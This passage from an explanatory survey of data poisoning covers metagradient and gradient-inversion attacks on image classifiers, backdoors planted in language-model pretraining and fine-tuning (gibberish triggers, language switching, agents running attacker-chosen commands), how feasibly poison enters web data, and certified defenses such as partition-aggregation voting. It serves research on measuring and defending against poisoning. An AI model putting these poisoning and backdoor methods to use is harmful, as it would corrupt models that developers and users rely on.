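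Both figures are far above 3%, but 3% poison still lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, almost two thirds of the drop that the target would have caused. The poison couldn't make the target a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but it still led training to a worse network than clean data would have. Also, if training stops before the gradient reaches zero, the victim's network may have parameters that no threshold of this kind rules out.

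Nor does poison above the threshold guarantee success, because training from a random start may end at a different stationary point.

### Following the effect through every training step

The attack in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates the validation loss through the actual training run, so it needs neither a target nor a vanishing gradient.

Write s_t for the state of training after t steps, which includes the parameters and anything else the training algorithm keeps in memory. Each step computes s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), where z stands for the pixels and labels of all the poison images. After T steps, φ is the loss of the finished network on validation data. The metagradient is the derivative of φ with respect to z:

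$$\frac{d\phi}{dz} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}, \qquad \lambda_T = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial s_T}, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}.$$

Here λ_t measures how a small change in the state at step t would affect the final loss. The attacker computes it from the last step to the first, and at each step adds the poison's direct effect on that step's update.

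Differentiating through the training steps can give a different result from the implicit derivative, as a model with one parameter shows. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the only training example is the number z, with loss (θ − z)²/2 and a step size of 0.5. The first step gives θ = 0.5z and the second gives θ = 0.75z. The second step contributes 0.5 to the derivative of the final θ with respect to z. The first step also contributes 0.5, but the second step halves this to 0.25, so the total is 0.75. The implicit derivative would be 1, which is correct only if training continues until θ reaches z.

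The calculation needs the states in reverse order. According to the paper, the simplest method, which stores every intermediate result, would take terabytes of memory even for a small MNIST network. Saving only the state after each step takes less memory, but still too much for large models.

The researchers' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the training run. Unlike back-gradient optimisation, it always runs training forwards, so it doesn't introduce reversal errors. All randomness, including the order of the data, must stay fixed so that each repetition produces the same states. The algorithm divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides the last segment in the same way until the remaining pieces are short enough to keep in memory. For a run of T steps, it stores about k log_k T states and repeats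 the training steps about log_k T times. With 2,048 steps, setting k = 2 requires about 22 stored states and 11 extra training runs, while k = 46 requires about 92 states but only two extra runs.

### Training that is smooth enough to attack

Even an exact metagradient may be useless to an attacker. With standard training procedures, the researchers often got infinite metagradients, and the finite ones generally did not help improve the poison.

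One reason is the length of the chain. If every step enlarges a small change by 1%, the change grows by a factor of more than 400 million over 2,000 steps. A slope can then mislead an attacker who follows it, because it is accurate only for changes in the poison that are too small to matter.

The researchers therefore looked for training procedures in which the slope changes more slowly. They call this property metasmoothness and measure it by training three networks. They train the first on the original images. For the second, they add a small random pattern to 1,000 of the images, and for the third, they add the same pattern at twice the strength. If training is smooth, a parameter that rises from the first network to the second should also rise from the second to the third.

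The score counts these agreements as +1 and disagreements as −1, and weights each parameter in proportion to its net change between the first and third networks. Suppose one parameter goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, and another from 0 to 0.1 to 0.05. The first parameter agrees and has a net change of 0.2, while the second disagrees and has a net change of 0.05. The score is (0.2 − 0.05)/0.25 = 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

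Several changes to ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, raised the score. The researchers widened the network and scaled down the output of its last layer. They also moved batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using each batch's average and spread, from after the activation function to before it. For the attack, they replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region, with average pooling. The smoothest versions were still almost as accurate as the best ones.

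When the researchers used metagradients to raise the validation loss of differently configured networks, they were much more successful with the smoother ones. An attacker who tried the same method on a standard network and failed might conclude that the network resists poisoning, when the obstacle is an unusable gradient.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. Their attacker controls the first 1,000 training images after a random shuffle. These images start out unchanged, and each round of the attack then works as follows:

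1. Train a new network from a random start on the 39,000 clean images and the current poison, in a random order.
2. Measure its loss on a batch of validation images.
3. Use REPLAY to find how this loss changes with every pixel and label of the poison.
4. Move each of these values by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Return any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest valid value, and make sure that each label is still a set of probabilities that add up to one.

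The last step allows labels such as "60% cat, 40% truck". Each round uses a new starting point and data order, so the attacker can't rely on the peculiarities of one training run.

Replacing one training image in forty with a poisoned one lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, or almost six points for each percentage point of poison. The paper gives 83% as the accuracy of a single-layer network trained on clean data, so the poisoning reduced accuracy more than removing most of the network's depth would have.

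Gradient Cancelling had reduced this network's accuracy by less than one point. Between the two tests, the search for an effective attack changed but the network's vulnerability did not, as with ResNet-18 between 2022 and 2023.

The same poison also reduced the standard network's performance by 10.2 points, so the smooth training procedure probably hadn't created the weakness. Smooth training was needed only to find the poison. If a network is hard to attack directly, an attacker can therefore prepare the poison using a smooth copy of it.

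### How far the comparison with Gradient Cancelling holds

The contrast between one point and fourteen depends on the threat model. With unrestricted pixel values, Gradient Cancelling had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, nearly as much as the metagradient attack lowered ResNet-9's. The 2025 paper attributes its much lower figure for Gradient Cancelling to requiring valid images.

This may not be the full explanation. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison on MNIST, about half or more of the damage remained, whereas on CIFAR-10 over 90% of it disappeared. The proportions needn't match, because the datasets and networks differ. But the experiment with halved weights showed that the choice of target also matters a great deal, and the 2025 paper doesn't report which targets the researchers tried. A better target might have made Gradient Cancelling a stronger competitor.

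The 2025 attacker replaces images, while Lu and colleagues' attacker adds them, but this difference probably matters little. When Lu and colleagues tried replacing a random 3% of the data on MNIST instead, the loss of accuracy grew by only 0.07 to 0.25 points.

The labels could matter more, because the metagradient attacker optimises them along with the pixels, while the poison in Lu and colleagues' experiments kept its original labels. The 2025 paper doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the pixels. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the freedom to change labels rather than from a better search, and an attacker limited to correct labels might do much less harm.

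Other features of the experiment also weaken the attack. The attacker can't choose which 1,000 images to replace, although removing the most useful ones would presumably do more damage. The search also follows the slope of the validation loss, so it can stop at a local maximum. The network's true worst-case accuracy may therefore be well below 78%.

The result covers one dataset, one budget and one small network. The paper's main text says training lasted 12 epochs (passes through the data), but its table of settings lists 18, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check which is right. Metagradients also require a lot of computation. Computing each one involves differentiating through a calculation that already contains derivatives, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, in addition to the repeated training steps.

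### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

When a server averages gradients from many workers, one malicious worker who can send any gradient can ruin the model by sending one large enough to outweigh the others. Data poisoning looks weaker because the attacker can only supply examples, which limits the gradients they can produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while the gradient has one entry for every network parameter, so most gradients don't correspond to any image.

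Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much of the damage from malicious gradients an attacker can reproduce with images. They borrowed gradient inversion, a technique developed to reconstruct private training images from their gradients. The attacker starts with a malicious gradient and searches for valid images and labels that would produce something close to it.

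The most successful version imitated an attack called "Little is Enough". The attacker estimates the average clean gradient and how much each entry varies between examples, then shifts each entry of the average by a chosen multiple of its variation. The resulting gradient is harmful but not wildly different from a clean one. The attacker knows the network's current parameters and has similar data, but doesn't see the other images in the batch.

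Three of four training runs on a small convolutional network diverged when 1% of each batch was poisoned and training used plain stochastic gradient descent. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to random guessing. The attack failed with Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update, and the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%. Even when the attacker controlled 20% of each batch, the best accuracy was at least 61%, though in the slowest case the network took 34 epochs to reach it instead of 4.

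Sending the malicious gradients directly reduced the network's accuracy to about 10% under both training algorithms, even at 1%. The image-based attack therefore failed against Adam because it is difficult to imitate these gradients with images. A better search might find closer imitations, or suitable images might not exist.

These figures do not bound A* for a fixed poisoned dataset, because the attacker makes new poison at every training step, as the label-flipping attacker of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi does. Bouaziz and colleagues chose this threat model to compare images and gradients on equal terms, and they call it impractical for now.

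### Poison aimed at inactive neurons

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient inversion to make a fixed set of poisoned data before the victim starts training. The attack targets a weakness of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. If a neuron's input is negative for every training example, it always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it may stay inactive for the rest of training.

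The attacker first alters a private copy of the network, either by training it on examples in a harmful order or by rearranging its weights so that negative ones reinforce each other. The attacker then computes the altered copy's gradient for one class of digits and creates images that produce a gradient in the same direction. The victim starts training from different parameters and shuffles these images with the clean data, so the attack has to work through the images alone.

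Li and colleagues added 200 such images with one label to the 60,000 MNIST training images, a ratio of 0.33%. After five epochs, accuracy was about 86–88% for nine of the ten labels with the first method and around 87% for eight with the second, compared with about 96% after clean training. This is a large loss for so little poison, but the evidence is limited because they ran each condition with only one random seed. They also compared the results only with clean training, so we don't know how much damage 200 arbitrary images would have done.

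The damage may also be temporary. With the second method, poison labelled "six" held accuracy at 86–87% for four epochs, but accuracy jumped to about 94–95% in the fifth. Li and colleagues caution that the other networks might also recover with more training. The poisoned networks may have stopped recognising one of the ten digits, which would cause a loss of about this size and would also fit the sudden recovery. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results can't confirm this.

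In one comparison, adding more poison did less damage. Li and colleagues added 200 images for each of the ten labels, 2,000 in all, and under both methods accuracy had returned almost to the clean level by the end of the five epochs. An attacker with a budget of 2,000 images could have done more harm by adding only the 200 with a single label. Accuracy under a heuristic attack can therefore rise as the budget grows, even though worst-case accuracy cannot.

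## Poisoning tests on language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In pretraining, developers train it on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. They then train it further, in post-training, on smaller, selected datasets to turn it into a chatbot or an agent that operates software.

The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10 trains a new model in every round of its search, which would take far too much computation with a large language model. Pretraining a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Researchers therefore write the poison in advance, mix it into the data and train once for each amount or kind of poison they want to compare. Even so, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in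 *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the cost of pretraining limited the number of settings they could test.

Fixed poison still gives a valid lower bound on vulnerability, but the bound is probably looser than for image classifiers because the poison isn't adjusted to the model. Most of these tests use backdoor attacks, so they give a lower bound on the success rate of those attacks, not on the loss of general accuracy.

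### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models usually train on more data, so the same percentage meant more poisoned documents, which made large models seem harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

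They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much data and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

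The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of texts generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is high when text is improbable. A value of 100 means that the tokens have a typical probability of 1%. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

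The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A safety limit expressed as a percentage can therefore mislead. Suppose a developer tests the smallest model with 100 poisoned documents, or 0.0014% of its data, sees no effect and concludes that this share is safe. For the largest model, the same share is about 2,200 documents, almost nine times the number needed for the attack.

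The "near-constant" finding is fairly coarse, because the researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500). The smallest sufficient number could be 110 for one model and 240 for another. Measurements during training suggest closer agreement, at least with 500 documents, where the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout. The figure of 250 is also only an upper bound on the number an attacker needs, since 100 better documents might have succeeded.

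Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switches its answers to another language. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples achieved a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed did depend on other settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90.

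### Whether the effect survives later training

Zhang and colleagues asked in 2024 whether post-training removes what an attacker plants in pretraining. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones.

One study tested four poisoning attacks on language models. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or accept a false fact. All the effects except compliance with harmful requests persisted through post-training. Some models still wrote gibberish in response to every triggered prompt, and this attack remained effective when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

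The failed attack did not make the models' answers to triggered prompts more harmful, but it often made those answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, in which case a stronger model might be easier to attack this way.

Souly and colleagues largely removed their language-switching backdoor. Training on about 100 clean examples of the opposite behaviour brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. These examples targeted the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not think to include them.

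### Better poison at the same budget

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show how much the wording of the poison can matter. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose. One version of the poison imitated conversations, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, and the other described the same behaviour in ordinary prose.

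The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, whether it was written as conversations or as prose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of triggered prompts when the poison was conversations and 92.7% when it was prose. With a second, rarer kind of trigger, the success rates were 0.0% for conversations and 10.5% for prose. A researcher who tested only conversations with the rarer trigger would have found no sign of the vulnerability.

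A prompt counts as a success in these rates if at least one of 32 attempts works. If the attempts are independent, an average success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because the same rule applies to both.

The near-constant number of documents also seems to depend on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for gibberish, whereas 2,500 gave Hu and colleagues a success rate of only 1.4% in a single run with the rarer trigger. The effect of model size is also unsettled. The prose version's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted preferences without a trigger and found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, with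 about 40% remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million.

Hu and colleagues rewrote the poison using hand-designed rules and didn't optimise it against a model. Souly and colleagues mention a gradient-based attack on language models by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, which teaches a model responses to particular prompts that never appear in the training data. This is closer to the attacks on image classifiers, but it also targets specific responses rather than general accuracy.

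### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a fixed set of poison more effective, though one might expect it to weaken the poison or make no difference. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer only in German. Every request for a list contained a trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written without the trigger or the German instruction, the model answered 72% of triggered questions in German and none of the others.

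Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the same task, so the poisoned data doesn't determine which of them training links to German. A simplified calculation shows how clean data could resolve this ambiguity. Let a be the strength of the link between the task and German, and b the strength of the link between the trigger and German. The poison alone requires a + b = 1. If training also keeps a² + 4b² as small as possible, which penalizes the link to the trigger more heavily, the result is a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Clean examples of the task push a to zero, so b must rise to 1. The trigger then pushes the model much more strongly towards German on questions unrelated to number lists.

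More poison can do less damage, as with the poison aimed at inactive neurons. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the 30,000 training examples were poisoned, and it was zero when all of them were. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data also strengthened the poison in a small classifier of handwritten digits, but their experiments on language models cover only fine-tuning.

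### How much poison could enter web data

A lower bound matters in practice only if an attacker could poison as much data as the test assumes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large datasets and described two ways to insert malicious examples into them. At the time they knew of no real attack of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper's estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia. Since Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for one open model, they estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that model's data, well above the 0.1% in their own experiments.

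That figure is now out of date for some datasets. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, and general web pages make up most of the rest. They therefore studied comments that an attacker could post under other people's pages. They didn't post any, but inserted text into stored copies of web pages and ran these through the usual extraction and filtering steps. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is then

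$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

At this rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting.

However, the comparison with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues favors the attacker, because those documents were much longer. They had about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 9,400 words for 250 comments. Neither study shows that so little text is enough to poison a model.

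Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The attack that needed only 250 documents was meant to cause gibberish, so it may be one of the easier ones to stop.

### General accuracy and standard benchmarks

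The backdoors planted in pretraining barely affected general accuracy. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned average is useless as a bound on worst-case accuracy A* because it is no lower than the clean score. In tests by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor changed none of eight benchmark scores by more than one percentage point.

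Benchmark scores can make a clean model look more suspicious than a poisoned one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without poisoned data and tested it on 100 easy science questions. Its score fell from 95% to 50% after clean fine-tuning, but only to 75% after poisoned fine-tuning. They suspect the drop was smaller because the poisoned dataset was more varied.

The effect of false facts is harder to separate from a model's accuracy, because they can change answers to ordinary questions without any trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2025), a patient-safety site run by a US health agency. The trade site HealthManagement.org concludes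 in *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* that conventional benchmarks are not a sufficient check. Alber and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts.

A benchmark can miss this damage because it contains few questions on the poisoned topics. If they make up 1% of the questions, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most one percentage point, but a patient who asks about one of these topics may get dangerous advice. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) gives similar evidence for fine-tuning. Versions of GPT-4o trained on clean and on poisoned medical data had mostly similar scores on three standard medical benchmarks.

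Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general quality directly. They pretrained pairs of models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where ε is the poison's share of the data. The constant C and the exponent a changed with model size and during training. To get a measurable effect, the researchers used larger shares than the backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small ones.

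The formula keeps the poison fixed as the dose changes, but an attacker could change both. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the clean loss is θ²/2 and the loss on the poison is (θ − p)²/2, where the attacker chooses p. If poison makes up a share ε of the training mixture, training gives θ = εp, so the clean loss rises by ε²p²/2. For a fixed p, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. But an attacker who can set p = 1/ε raises the clean loss by 0.5 however small ε is. Real text limits the attacker's choices, but the most damage it could do is unknown. The curve that Halder and colleagues measured therefore gives a lower bound on the possible damage at each share, and extending it towards zero wouldn't identify a safe amount of poison.

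## Certificates and exact solutions that limit every attack

A certificate must hold for every permitted poison set. This is hard to prove for ordinary training, because a poisoned example changes the parameters and, through them, every later gradient. The most common solution for image classifiers is to change the learner to limit each training example's influence.

### Voting among networks trained on separate data

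*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts that share no examples, trains one network on each part, and has the networks vote on every test input. An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. The argument assumes that the attacker completely controls any network whose data has changed, so it doesn't depend on how the networks learn.

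Suppose 34 of 50 networks classify an image as a cat, 11 as a dog and five as something else. The most harmful thing an attacker can do with one insertion is to turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which reduces the lead of 23 by two. After 11 such changes, cat still wins by 23 votes to 22. After a twelfth, dog could win by the same margin. The prediction therefore withstands any 11 insertions or deletions. In general, if the winning class has n₁ votes and its strongest rival has n₂, the number of changes it withstands is

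$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes because the image may leave one part and enter another. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part using the sum of its pixel values, which an alteration can change. Six altered images could therefore change 12 votes, and the prediction in the example withstands only five. Assigning images by their position in the dataset would be worse, since one insertion could move every later image to a different part.

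If the attacker can only flip labels, the images are trustworthy, and Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part without using its label. A flip then affects only one vote, so a lead of 34 votes to 11 withstands 11 flips. Every network can also learn features from all the images, though it sees the labels only in its own part. With 1,000 networks and about 50 labels for each, the ensemble classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and half had certificates against 392 flips. When each network saw only its own 50 images, the ensemble's accuracy was 44.5%.

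A specialised version for MNIST ones and sevens had a certified accuracy of 95.5% even with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels flipped. This is probably because the images fall into two groups even without labels, so the labels only have to determine which group is which.

The vote count can still understate how many flips a prediction withstands, because it treats a network's vote as lost after one flip, though the network might keep it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) therefore distinguishes such lower bounds from exact certificates, which give the true number.

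### Certified accuracy at different budgets

The lead can't exceed k votes, so no certificate of this kind can cover more than k/2 changes. Using more networks raises this limit but leaves less data for each. On CIFAR-10, 50 networks trained on about 1,000 images each were 56.4% accurate on average and 70.2% accurate when they voted. With 250 networks, these figures fell to 35.2% and 55.7%.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains better certificates by using each example in several networks. It divides the data into kd small parts and trains kd networks, each on d of the parts. An inserted example can then change d of the kd votes, the same share as before, but some of those d networks may already vote against the winning class, so that class can lose fewer votes.

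With k = 50 and d = 2, for example, there are 100 networks, and each insertion affects two of them. If both vote for cat, the insertion can reduce cat's lead over dog by four votes. If one already votes for dog, the attacker gains nothing from controlling it, and the lead falls by at most two votes. The original method always assumes the larger loss.

The table compares the two methods, with k = 1,200 for MNIST and k = 50 for the other datasets. Finite Aggregation uses d = 32, so it trains 38,400 networks for MNIST and 1,600 for each of the others.

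| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Share of training set | Certified, original method | Certified, Finite Aggregation | Clean accuracy, Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.17% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 400 | 0.67% | 61.8% | 64.3% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.006% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02% | 46.4% | 50.3% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 19.4% | 19.9% | 70.4% |
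| German traffic signs | 15 | 0.04% | 64.1% | 66.3% | 88.6% |

These figures limit A* from both sides even without an attack. An attacker can choose to change nothing, so the worst-case accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble with ten changes, A* is between 50.3% and 70.4%, a gap of 20 points. For MNIST with 100 changes, the gap is only three points.

Part of the gap exists because these certificates treat each test image separately. Wang and colleagues also calculated the worst effect a single insertion or deletion could have on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. With Finite Aggregation, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which is 1.1 points below the clean accuracy.

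For larger budgets, Chen and colleagues use the integer program described earlier to find the most predictions that one shared poison set can change. To save time, they can split the test images into small groups, solve the program for each group and add the results. The total is still a valid upper limit, because one poison set shared by all the groups can't change more predictions than a separate worst-case set for each group.

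Their limit is the best possible given only the votes and which networks use which examples, but real poison may have less control over a network's vote than they assume.

A different voting rule can also help. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), the two classes with the most votes advance to a second round, where every network chooses between them. If the five networks that voted for neither cat nor dog all prefer cat, cat wins the second round by 39 votes to 11. An attacker would then need at least 14 changes to make dog win, instead of 12. The certificate must also rule out attacks that eliminate cat in the first round or bring a third class into the second. *Run-Off Election* claimed the best certified accuracy against general poisoning at the time.

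### How much data a prediction needs

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how far any learner could improve on these results. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to make a correct prediction, then no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than some constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into N/n parts, training a model on each, and taking a vote would already come within a constant factor of this limit.

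If the conjecture is true, a learner that needs less data should allow larger certificates. If a learner needs 1,000 images, a dataset of 50,000 can supply 50 parts, and the vote can withstand at most 25 changes. If it needs only 50 images, the same dataset can supply 1,000 parts, and the vote can withstand at most 500 changes.

The classifier in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) needs only a few labelled examples of each class because it starts from a pretrained model such as CLIP, which matches images with text. It measures the distance from the test image to each example, discards the largest and smallest distances for each class, and averages the rest. It then combines this average with information from the text of the class label.

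Discarding extreme distances limits the effect of poison. For example, if the distances to five examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, discarding the highest and lowest gives an average of 3. An attacker who replaces one example can raise this average to at most 4, by replacing the nearest example with a very distant one, or lower it to at least 2, by replacing the most distant with a very close one. If the correct class's range of possible averages lies entirely below those of all the other classes, no permitted poison can change the prediction.

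On Tiered-ImageNet, a collection of everyday images, Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92% with three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method that didn't use the label text. The certificate assumes that the attacker can change only the few labelled examples, so it doesn't cover poison in the data used to pretrain the model.

### Random samples and noise

The ensembles of Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, rely on random sampling instead of fixed parts. Each network trains on a small random sample of the data. If an attacker has altered 2% of the training set and each network draws 30 examples, the probability that a network draws no poison is

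$$0.98^{30} \approx 54.5\%.$$

The attacker may control the other 45.5% of the votes. This argument alone guarantees that a prediction is safe only if the correct class leads by more than 91 percentage points, because the attacker can move votes from the correct class to a rival.

Rose and Oprea also add random noise to the images. If the attacker can change each image only slightly, the noise makes a poisoned image hard to distinguish from the clean one, so even the networks trained on poisoned images mostly vote as they would have without the poison. The noise also protects against a backdoor trigger in the test image, but too much noise makes the images impossible to classify.

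On MNIST ones and sevens, with 2% of the training images poisoned, the certified accuracy was over 45%. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range. An earlier method that added noise but trained every network on the full dataset gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. On the full MNIST dataset with no trigger, limiting the pixel changes to a distance of 2 gave almost no benefit.

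These certificates require 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They are also statistical, because Rose and Oprea estimate the vote from a finite sample of networks and allow a 0.1% chance of error. Their main experiments report certified accuracy but don't attack the same ensemble, so they don't measure the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Noise can also go into the training algorithm itself. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients so that changing one example can alter the probability of any outcome only slightly. In a simplified case, each change can multiply a probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. If a network misclassifies a test image in 10% of clean training runs, then after 16 changes it does so in at most

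$$10\% \times e^{1.6} \approx 49.5\%$$

of them. The correct answer therefore remains the most common one. This guarantee covers all random seeds together.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) compares certificates of this kind with partition aggregation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It points out that an earlier analysis ignored how the sensitivity of training grows as the attacker changes more examples. Such an omission could make a certificate invalid, so a surprisingly strong guarantee is a reason to check the proof as well as the experiment.

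### Following every possible training run

Certificates for ensembles don't apply to a single network trained in the usual way. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues leave the training procedure unchanged and calculate a region that contains every set of parameters the poison could produce. In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each parameter, and they update these intervals after every training step.

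A model with one parameter θ shows how the interval widens. θ starts at 0, and the loss on each training value z is (θ − z)²/2, so the gradient is θ − z. Three of the four training values are clean and equal to 0, and the attacker can set the fourth anywhere between −1 and 1. Each step uses all four values, with a step size of 0.5.

1. At θ = 0, the clean gradients are zero and the poison's gradient is between −1 and 1. The average is between −0.25 and 0.25, so after the step θ is between −0.125 and 0.125.
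2. Each clean gradient is now between −0.125 and 0.125, and the poison's gradient is between −1.125 and 1.125. The average is between −0.375 and 0.375, which can move θ by up to 0.1875. The new interval is therefore −0.3125 to 0.3125.

The first interval is exact, but the second is too wide, because θ can't go beyond ±0.1875 after two steps. If the first step leaves θ at 0.125, the clean values move it back towards zero in the second step. The interval calculation doesn't account for this, because it combines the highest θ with a gradient that could occur only at the lowest θ.

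The error grows with every step. After ten steps the calculated interval is about ±14.2, while the true range is still within ±0.25. Once the interval includes parameters that would misclassify every test example, the certified accuracy is 0%. This result is valid but doesn't show whether the model is easy or hard to poison.

Sosnin and colleagues also describe tighter versions that solve an optimisation problem at each step instead of using intervals. But any method that replaces the true set of reachable parameters with a larger, simpler one risks this kind of growth.

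### The whole training run as one optimisation problem

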